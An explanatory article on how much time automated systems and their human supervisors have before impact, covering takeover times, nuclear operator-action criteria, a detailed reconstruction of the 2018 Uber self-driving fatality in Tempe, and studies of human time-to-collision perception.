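# Time-pressured machine decisions: how long a machine has before impact, and how long the people supervising it have

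## Time to impact and time left to act

Automated systems steer cars, adjust the trim of airliners and pick targets for air-defence missiles. A person still supervises most of them, and the argument that the system is safe often depends on that person stepping in when something goes wrong. Whether they can do so depends largely on time. Distance and speed determine when a car will reach a stationary lorry. Before then, a sensor must detect the lorry, software must confirm that it is real, a warning must reach the driver, the driver must understand it, and the car must still have room to brake. If too little time remains for the driver to respond, only the machine can prevent the crash.

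### The quantities

*Time to impact* is the number of seconds until collision if nothing changes. Road-safety engineers call it time to collision, and for a car closing on an object it is distance divided by closing speed. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, defines it more generally as the shortest time until the predicted distance between two road users reaches zero, or infinity if their predicted paths never meet. The value is therefore only as good as the prediction, and according to the review, it becomes much less valid at intersections with most motion models. The prediction is less prone to error for a stationary obstacle straight ahead.

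A manoeuvre takes distance to complete, so it has to begin some time before impact. The *latest useful action time* is the last moment at which braking, steering or another manoeuvre can still prevent the collision. For braking, it follows from the stopping distance. A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so the brakes must come on at least v/2a seconds before the car would otherwise hit.

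Steering can often start later than braking. In *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), the last swerve that still cleared a crossing pedestrian began 0.42 s before impact. Braking at 11 m/s², which is very hard for a road car, could not have avoided the collision. By the formula above, a car braking that hard with 0.42 s left can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 33 km/h or less.

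Three more terms bring in the person:

- *Time available* is the seconds a person has to notice, understand and decide, after subtracting the system's delay and the time the manoeuvre needs.
- *Time required* is the seconds a given person needs to notice, understand and begin an effective response.
- *Time margin* is time available minus time required. When it is negative, the person cannot prevent the impact.

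Written out in full:

time margin = time to impact at detection − system delay before the person is told − time the manoeuvre needs − time the person needs

Other papers define these intervals differently. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), which studies collision warnings sent to cars over a mobile network, defines "time available" as the interval between the driver's first evasive action and the collision, and compares it with the time the car needs to stop. This interval excludes the time the driver spends thinking before acting. The system delay in the paper includes the transmission time and a further 400 ms for the receiving device to process the alert and notify the driver. At 110 km/h, a car travels 12 m in those 400 ms.

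### A car at 110 km/h

Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h, or 30.6 m/s, and its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle at 150 m. At that speed, the time to impact is 4.9 s. Braking at 7 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, takes 67 m. The car covers the other 83 m in 2.7 s, so braking must begin by then to avoid a collision. The system spends 1 s confirming the obstacle before it alerts the driver, who then has 1.7 s to start braking.

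A driver who has been looking elsewhere may need 2.7 s, so the margin is about −1 s. The driver starts braking with 36 m left and hits the obstacle at roughly 74 km/h. If the car had braked by itself after its one second of confirmation, it would have had 119 m left and could have stopped with a gentle deceleration of 3.9 m/s².

Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. The average driver's margin rises to zero if the sensors detect the obstacle at 180 m, or if the car is travelling at 96 km/h. A higher speed both shortens the time to impact and requires earlier braking. Swerving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s, which in theory turns the deficit into a surplus of 0.3 s. But the driver would need to know that the next lane was empty, and a driver who has only just looked up may not.

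The 2.7 s figure is uncertain. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) takes an average of 2.72 s from an earlier meta-analysis, and the results of single studies fall well above and below it. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, the signal telling the driver to resume control, to the driver's first conscious input, usually a small turn of the wheel or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% down. The example optimistically assumes full braking from that moment. However, most experiments give people more time than this emergency would. In *Takeover Time*, Marc Green, a writer on driver reaction times, puts the usual interval between request and system limit at five to nine seconds and notes that people respond faster when it is shorter. So −1 s is a rough estimate for an average driver. Someone who took over within 1.7 s and braked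 hard would stop in time.

### Driver assistance and conditional automation

How long a driver needs to act depends on what the driver was supposed to be doing. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. This is commonly called driver assistance, but SAE calls it partial driving automation and uses "driver assistance" for Level 1. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives by itself in set conditions. The driver, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, may look away but must respond to a takeover request.

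The levels describe the role that the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. This affects the subtraction because a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching may need as long to recover as a Level 3 driver, but without a takeover request to prompt them. The system may not even warn of an obstacle, since the driver is meant to see it unaided.

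Even for an attentive driver, it is hard to tell when the time required starts. Erazo and Campbell (2022), in *Predicting Driver Emergency Response Onset using Time-to-Impact*, showed 20 people recordings of a simulated drive in which other vehicles cut in 3 or 6 s before impact, and asked them to brake when they judged it necessary. When the other vehicle came from a side road, people braked on average within a narrow range of time to impact, regardless of how that vehicle had been moving. This did not hold for vehicles turning left across their path. The participants were watching recordings and expected to brake, so the result may not carry over to ordinary driving. If it does, an alert driver who sees a hazard sooner will not always act sooner, because part of what looks like reaction time is waiting to see whether the threat is real.

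### How far ahead a machine and a person can work

The highway planner in *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (2025) took 54 ms on average to produce a new stretch of path, over more than 590,000 planning cycles on recorded traffic. That fits within a re-planning period of a tenth of a second. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a planner on a real test vehicle that updated its path 10 to 11 times a second, with about 93 ms from input to output. The lower-level chassis controller typically runs every 20 ms or less. A planner at this rate can revise its path about 27 times while the average driver in the example is taking over. But it can't plan around an obstacle that its sensors have not yet detected, so it is limited by sensor range, for which the law sets a minimum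 in some cars.

A person who was not watching must leave the other task, look up, find the hazard and see what surrounds it before they can sensibly choose an action. Green points out that a driver watching the road usually detects and locates a hazard in the same glance, and often recognises it too. A takeover request is typically a tone or a vibration, which gives no information about where or what the hazard is. Some designs add a spoken hint about its location, but Green reports that this apparently does not improve the response.

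Machines can also be slow to decide, and some recent driving models are slow because they reason in words before choosing a path. One of them, *FactorDrive* (2026), took a mean of 3.46 s per decision on a data-centre processor, longer than the average human takeover. In the 110 km/h example, that would leave 1.4 s when braking needs 2.2 s, so the machine would also be too late unless the car had a faster emergency-braking system as backup. Its developers expect that compressing the model will reduce the delay.

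A model's headline speed can also mislead, because the time margin depends on the end-to-end time, from handling inputs to publishing a plan. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set a deadline of 1.2 s for driving models running on a real vehicle. The median computation time of its best-scoring candidate, DriveVA, was within the deadline, but every plan missed it once the researchers included input handling and publishing.

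Generating an explanation need not delay steering, though. *GridDriver* (2026) issues its plan in about 33 ms, then takes about another 153 ms to write a one-sentence explanation, spreading that work over later sensor frames so that the next plan is not late.

### The same subtraction in nuclear plants

For decades, nuclear engineers have compared the time operators have to act with the time they need, usually in minutes. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests for deciding whether a safety action could be left to operators or had to be automatic. Its successor, the society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), remains in force.

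The *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines*, published in 2012 by an American power-industry research institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set out the arithmetic most clearly. The analyst starts with the system time window, which runs from the start of the event until the action would no longer help. Subtracting the delay before operators acknowledge an alarm or other cue gives the time available. The time required is the time for detection, diagnosis and decision plus the time to carry out the action, including walking to the equipment and putting on protective gear. The action counts as feasible only if the time available exceeds the time required. If it does not, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1 or leaves the action out of the risk model. The guidelines include execution in the time required, whereas the car example subtracted braking from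 the time available, but the margin is the same. *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, from the trade publication Fire Engineering, also calls the difference between time available and time required the time margin.

EPRI and NRC also address whose time to use. In their example, the quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but all 65 crews tested finish within 35, so the analyst should use 35 minutes. On the same principle, a carmaker would plan for slow drivers, and the −1 s in the driving example would become more negative.

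A newer method from the NRC, named IDHEAS-ECA and published in 2022, replaces the two numbers with two probability distributions and calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available:

P(time required > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

F(t) is the probability that a crew has finished by time t, and g is the probability density of the time available. The NRC recommends a skewed curve for the time required, because most crews cluster around a typical time and a few take far longer. In one of its examples, the median time required is 20 minutes and 95% of crews finish within 24, while the median time available is 30 minutes, with a 95th percentile of 35. Subtracting the medians leaves ten minutes to spare, but if both times follow lognormal curves, the crew still runs out of time in about 1 case in 400. The NRC's software does not accept a single number for the time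 required, because single estimates can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions (Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues, 2024, *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*).

Enough time does not guarantee the right action. The NRC calculates the chance of a mistake separately from the chance of running out of time, then combines the two. Time pressure counts toward the chance of a mistake because it depends on how urgent people think the situation is, which they may misjudge.

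Several nuclear regulators go further and give operators almost no role in the first minutes. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically in fast-acting faults and to need no human help for about 30 minutes. During that time, operators may start a safety system but should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly. European reactor regulators also use the 30-minute figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

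ONR calls the thirty-minute figure a design principle; it is not a measurement of how long operators take. It assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when there are many alarms and people understand the situation poorly. ONR's timeline otherwise matches the car example closely. The operator's time runs from when the plant indicates the problem to the last moment when the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state.

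In the United States, the NRC took up a time criterion of this kind in 1978. In its 1982 assessment, *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, it assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000. It used those rates in a ranking exercise that it considered very uncertain. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without adding a requirement, because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

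The British rule allows exceptions for people who are already engaged in the task. ONR's example is a crane driver who is in control when the alarm sounds, faces only a few possible faults and has one correct response to all of them, stopping the crane. ONR would credit that driver with reacting in less than 30 minutes. A driver watching a film in a conditionally automated car also gets an alarm, but is not in control when it sounds and may have to choose between braking and steering.

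## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Uber intended the software to eventually drive set routes without human help (SAE Level 4), but during testing it paid an operator to watch the road at all times and take over in an emergency. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, spent most of the last six seconds before impact looking down.

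### The last six seconds

The car's computers logged what the software detected and did, and a camera filmed Vasquez, so investigators could reconstruct the crash in unusual detail. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

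| Time before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | 44 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg: "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 | Lidar: unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
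| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency; one-second pause begins | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
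| 0.2 s | 40.5 | Pause ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | 37 | Off | Brakes |

The car slowed slightly before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn. The system planned another slowdown 0.2 s before impact, but the log does not show whether this one began before Vasquez took the wheel.

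### A new object each time

The radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 m away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop within its own braking limits. The software then took 4.4 s to determine that she was on a collision course.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of following that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal. The software could still predict that the person would cross from their observed speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

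Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg's past positions would have shown her moving sideways. Green estimates in *Death By Uber Part 2* that she was walking at about 1.9 m/s, which would have taken her more than 8 m across in those 4.4 s. Even when a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted the wrong goal, because it expected a "bicycle" in the next lane to continue along that lane.

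At 1.5 s before impact, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object at the left of the car's lane and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, into the space the car was going to use, and within 0.3 s the plan no longer worked.

### Action suppression

Uber limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g). It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed at least 1.4 s to go from zero to 7 m/s².

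If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and followed a fixed sequence:

1. For one second it held back its planned braking. Uber called this action suppression. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alert sounded.
2. If the car could now avoid the collision within the limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
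3. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, Uber added the pause because it worried about false alarms. Software still in development sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, and each false detection could have set off an extreme manoeuvre. A needless emergency stop can itself cause a crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many of those rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking.

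The trade-off can be put as a simple inequality. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, hard braking is worthwhile when

p × harm that braking prevents > (1 − p) × harm from a needless hard stop

Waiting improves the software's estimate of p, but it also makes braking less able to prevent harm, and at 43 mph it does so quickly. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the pause began and travelled nearly 19 m before the pause ended.

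The order of the steps created a further problem. The pause began only when the car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. A second later, a real obstacle still in the way would require even harder braking. The software could therefore reach step 2 only if the hazard had eased, for example because the person had moved clear or the software had corrected a bad prediction. If a real hazard stayed in the way, the software only gave an alert and slowed the car gently. This left the operator as the main safeguard in the emergencies with the least time.

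The NTSB gives no separate reason for the rule against braking to reduce crash severity. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* quotes the board's preliminary report, which says Uber disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Presumably the worry was again false alarms. Uber may also have thought that a hazard first detected too late to stop looks more like a sensor error than one the software has followed for several seconds, but that is a guess.

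### When braking had to begin

At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start at least 1.4 s before impact to stop in time. This assumes that full braking begins at once. The jerk limit moves the deadline earlier by roughly a/2j, where a is the maximum deceleration and j the maximum jerk:

latest useful action time ≈ v/2a + a/2j ≈ 1.4 s + 0.7 s = 2.1 s

The software registered the emergency 1.2 s before impact. Even without the one-second pause, that was about 0.9 s too late for the car to stop within Uber's limits.

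The Volvo could brake harder than those limits allowed. Tempe police found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which puts the deadline at 1.1 s. Stopping from the point where the software registered the emergency would have required a little over 8 m/s². That was more than Uber allowed, but in principle the car could still have stopped, with about a tenth of a second to spare. When the pause ended, the car was about 3.5 m from Herzberg, and stopping would have required around 46 m/s², about five times what the brakes could deliver.

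Braking 1.2 s before impact would have been worthwhile even without a full stop. If the car had immediately decelerated at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit letting braking build up at only 5 m/s³, the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph. In the last second or so, the jerk limit mattered more than the cap on braking force.

Earlier, gentler braking might have done more. Suppose the car had begun slowing 2.5 s before impact, when the software placed a bicycle in the next lane, and its braking had built up to just 3 m/s². It would have reached the same spot about 0.4 s later, at roughly 27 mph, and Herzberg would have walked nearly another metre, which might have been enough for her to get clear. But a car programmed this way would also slow for many cyclists who stay in their own lane.

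### The operator

Vasquez looked down 6 s before impact and looked up about 1 s before it. That was almost exactly the last moment at which full braking could have stopped the car, so she had no time to react. She began steering about a second after looking up, faster than the average takeover time of 2.7 s in experiments. The alert probably did not prompt her to steer, because it sounded only 0.18 s before she did, and Green puts the delay before a person begins to move their eyes towards something new at 0.2 s or more.

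Vasquez could respond when she had more warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 s later. In an emergency, the system first sounded an alert for a real hazard only after the one-second pause, when little could be done. Some driver-assistance systems on sale also hand back control in the last seconds before a crash. Green argues that Vasquez would normally have expected the car to alert her to trouble ahead, which would make silence seem reassuring.

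While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 s without a break. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that point.

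Uber had weakened the human supervision it depended on. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to log unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. According to Green's *Death By Uber 3*, it did so despite warnings from some employees. Uber's procedures told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and its policy banned phone use. Supervisors could have checked both using camera footage, but they rarely looked at it. When they did, over about ten months, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, though she had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

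### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her, and investigators who visited at night judged the street lighting bright enough to see her. They did not assume that an attentive driver would have seen her 5.6 s before impact, because the car was then finishing a bend and coming out from under an overpass, and drivers in bends mostly look along their own lane. At 3.9 s before impact, the car entered the straight, 74 m from the point of impact, as Herzberg stepped into the lane next to it. A driver scanning the road normally would have had her in view then.

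From this the board estimated that an attentive operator had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and start responding. This estimate may be about a second too cautious, because the board appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 s that the car takes to stop at 0.92 g. Braking has to begin only half the stopping time before the car would otherwise hit her, which is 1.1 s, plus a few tenths for the braking force to build up. On that basis, the operator had about 2.5 s from the start of the straight.

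It is harder to say when an ordinary attentive driver would have noticed her. Tempe police drove the same car towards an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the officer driving could see the stand-in from 194 m. The police then reduced this distance to 44 m, or 2.2 s, to allow for drivers who are not expecting a pedestrian. Since they expected a reaction to take 0.6 to 1.25 s, they judged the crash avoidable. But braking takes up half of the 2.2 s, leaving only 1.1 s to react, so even on the police's own figures some normal drivers would have failed to stop in time.

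Green goes further and argues that many normal drivers, perhaps most, would have hit Herzberg. He points out that the police put their stand-in near the car's lane, whereas Herzberg would have been on the median when the car was 194 m away. Applying the police corrections to 107 m instead leaves only about 1.2 s. That figure is weak because 107 m is NTSB's distance for the first radar detection, not the farthest distance at which a person could have seen her, and because Green doubts that the correction factors apply to this crash.

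His argument about visibility is more persuasive. A pedestrian on a collision course stays at almost the same angle in the driver's view, so there is little sideways movement to attract the eye. Herzberg was approaching from the left, away from the brightest part of the headlights. She would have looked small and dim until the last half to three-quarters of a second before impact. However, Uber had trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

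An attentive operator would probably have reduced the harm, but it is less certain that the car would have stopped. Even if full braking had begun only 0.8 s before impact, it would have cut the impact speed to about 21 mph.

### The brakes Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

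Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 s before impact and the automatic braking began 1.4 s before. With no help from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the 20 variations, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady speed. They may also overstate what the system could do. The NTSB gives the system's limits for pedestrians as a car speed of 43 mph and a speed reduction of 28 mph. The Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph, and slowing from that speed to under 10 mph would exceed the second limit too. Physical tests offer some support for the simulations, however. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed track with a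 standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

In the simulations, the factory system detected Herzberg at 50 m, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar first detected her. It would have started braking only 0.2 s before Uber's software registered an emergency. The main difference was that the factory system braked straight away, and would do so even if it could not prevent the crash.

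### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber shortened the one-second pause in stages, then removed it, and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so that the factory warning and emergency braking could stay on.

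When Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through its September 2018 software, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 s before the original impact. In the simulation, the car started braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other cases.

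Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, with the higher jerk limit, the car can start braking as late as about 1 s before impact, so recognition 1.2 s before impact would still be in time. The low speed made the trade-off much easier, so the result does not show that the car could have done without the pause at 45 mph.

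Each car again carried two people. When the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking inexplicable because the board's own analysis describes loss of vigilance as a predictable effect of supervising a reliable machine. His criticism of the design is fair, since it left no working safeguard once the operator looked away. But watching a programme during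 a shift is more than a gradual loss of vigilance, and the board also treated it as deliberate.

Prosecutors charged only the operator. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office took the case because Tempe's county had a possible conflict of interest. In March 2019 it found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. Wamsley (2019), in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, reports that the office also recommended expert analysis of what the operator would or should have seen that night.

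Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no trial tested the competing estimates of what she could have seen. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

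## How much time people think they have

People who have been in car crashes often report that time seemed to slow down. If it really did, an operator who looked up one second before impact, as Vasquez did in Tempe, might have had more usable time than a second normally gives. A related claim is that people in emergencies overestimate how much time they have and so act too late.

People who watch something come straight at them usually expect it to arrive sooner than it does, which is an error on the safe side. They are more likely to overestimate how long they have if the object is speeding up or is still too far away for them to see it approaching. Afterwards, they can also remember having had more time than they did, and a display can overstate the time left by counting down to the wrong moment.

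### The free-fall experiment

*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) tested whether frightened people see events in finer detail, as in slow motion, or only remember them as lasting longer. The researchers dropped volunteers backwards from a tower into a net, a 31 m fall that lasted 2.49 s.

Each volunteer wore a small display on the forearm that alternated a two-digit number with its negative image. The number is easy to read when the images alternate slowly, but above a certain speed they blend into a uniform patch. The researchers first measured this limit for each person on the ground. It averaged 47 ms in daylight and 33 ms at night, across 20 people. For the fall, they set the display 6 ms faster than the person's limit, so the number would be readable only if the person's vision had sped up.

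Seven of the volunteers also judged how long the fall lasted. After watching someone else drop, they imagined falling and timed it with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 s. After their own fall, they timed it from memory, averaging 2.96 s, or 36% longer. If their vision had sped up by the same 36%, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. They scored far lower, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

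The 36% is how much longer the second estimate was than the first. Compared with the actual time, the first was 13% too short and the second 19% too long. Because the estimates came from only seven people, the size of the effect is uncertain.

The reading test is good evidence that fear does not let people see more per second. It is weaker evidence about whether fear speeds up thinking, because the volunteers had nothing to decide and could not change the outcome. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) describes Arstila's rival view that the brain processes sensory information faster under extreme stress. If that is right, a driver might understand the scene sooner. But the driver would still have to move a foot to the pedal, and a car at 110 km/h would still need 67 m to stop.

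Emotions other than fear may also affect how long people think they had. A review of time perception in athletes, *The mind's clock in sport*, describes a study of novice skydivers in which the more frightened ones remembered a longer jump and the more excited ones a shorter one. The laboratory study *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* states its result in its title. A driver's recollection of having had "about three seconds" is therefore poor evidence of how long they had.

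### When an approach becomes visible

An approaching car fills more and more of the driver's view. Vision researchers call this expansion looming. An object of width S at distance d fills an angle θ, and if the closing speed is v, that angle grows at a rate θ̇. For small angles:

θ ≈ S/d

θ̇ ≈ Sv/d²

Dividing the first by the second gives

τ = θ/θ̇ = d/v

which is the time to impact. Lee proposed in 1976 that people judge the time from this ratio, called tau. Levulis (2016) calls the model elegant because it needs no separate judgement of speed or distance. It gives the right answer only if the closing speed stays constant. People also seem to use cruder cues, such as how large the object looked when they last saw it, according to evidence that Keshavarz (2017) reviews.

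People cannot use tau until the expansion is fast enough to notice. Below that threshold, as Wann and colleagues point out, the object appears motionless and the estimated time to arrival goes to infinity. People can then believe they have more time than they do. Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions* describes the usual case at night, in which a driver sees the tail-lights ahead from a long way off but cannot tell how fast the gap is closing. This is harmless in normal traffic, where closing speeds are low, but dangerous when the vehicle ahead has stopped.

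Researchers disagree about how fast the image of a vehicle ahead must expand before a driver can judge the closing speed. In laboratory, simulator and driving studies, people could judge relative speed once the expansion exceeded about 0.003 radians per second, whereas crash reconstructions have suggested a threshold about ten times higher. Mortimer (2014) argues for the lower value in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction "Thresholds" of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity*. In an example from a forensic consultants' paper on JurisPro, a driver at 65 mph cannot judge the closing speed on a stopped vehicle 8 feet wide until it is 195 feet away, about 2 s before impact, which implies a threshold near 0.02 radians per second.

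For a stationary car 1.8 m wide and a driver approaching at 110 km/h, the formula gives very different results:

| Threshold (radians per second) | Distance when expansion becomes noticeable | Time to impact | Time left before braking at 7 m/s² must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 135 m | 4.4 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.02 | 52 m | 1.7 s | −0.5 s |
| 0.03 | 43 m | 1.4 s | −0.8 s |

An attentive driver has a reasonable chance of stopping with the lowest threshold, but with the other two, a driver who relied on looming alone would hit the car. The figures may partly measure different things, since a person can detect a slight expansion before feeling any need to act on it, and crash reconstructions overrepresent drivers who responded late.

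Looming also gives less warning at higher speeds. If the closing speed doubles, the expansion becomes noticeable with about 30% less time left before impact.

### Early and late estimates

Once the expansion is visible, people underestimate the time to collision in most experiments. In *Time-to-collision judgments under realistic driving conditions* (2006), 51 drivers on a test track approached a vehicle ahead until the researchers blocked their view, 3.6 or 5.6 s before the projected collision. The drivers pressed a button when they felt they would have hit the vehicle, and consistently pressed too early. Their estimates were about as good after a one-second glimpse as after watching throughout, and doing mental arithmetic made little difference. The underestimate was smaller when the driver was travelling more slowly or closing faster.

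Studies with films and simulated objects mostly find that people expect contact too early. *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* cites a 1990 experiment by Schiff and Oldak in which people expected an approaching car to arrive 20 to 40% too early. The error tends to disappear at the shortest times. In *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli*, people generally underestimated times from 3.5 to 5 s, but not 3 s. The researchers suspect that people's estimates drift towards the average of the times in the experiment, which would lengthen their estimates of the shortest ones. *Action ability modulates time-to-collision judgments* found that people also expect contact sooner when the object is threatening or their movement is restricted.

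People overestimate the time in other conditions:

- **Acceleration.** People tend to assume that an accelerating object will keep its current speed. *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration* reports that even telling people their error after each attempt did not help.
- **Small size.** Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels (2023), in *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors*, describe the size-arrival effect, in which people expect small objects too late and large ones too early.
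- **Fog.** Earlier studies found longer estimates in fog, but Wessels, in *How do adverse weather conditions affect pedestrians' time-to-collision judgments?*, notes that they did not control for how late the vehicle became visible.
- **Motion across the view.** Wilson and Lei (2025), in *The effects of automation level and takeover lead time on time-to-collision judgments*, had 17 people take over from a simulated automated system and judge when two objects moving across a screen would meet. They overestimated the time, and were less accurate when they had less of it.

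Acceleration probably matters most for a driver following another car. Suppose two cars are travelling at 110 km/h, 30 m apart, and the front one starts braking at 5 m/s². At that instant the closing speed is zero, so tau, the distance divided by the closing speed, is infinite. If the second driver does nothing, the cars collide 3.5 s later. Tau falls quickly during those 3.5 s, but it overstates the time left throughout.

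All these people were watching the object and knew they had to judge it. Someone looking at a phone doesn't see the object expand and can rely only on habit. People can also be wrong about who will act. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) describes an earlier test-track study in which about a third of drivers hit an obstacle after supervising a nearly perfect driver-assistance system for 30 minutes. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

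### Response follows urgency

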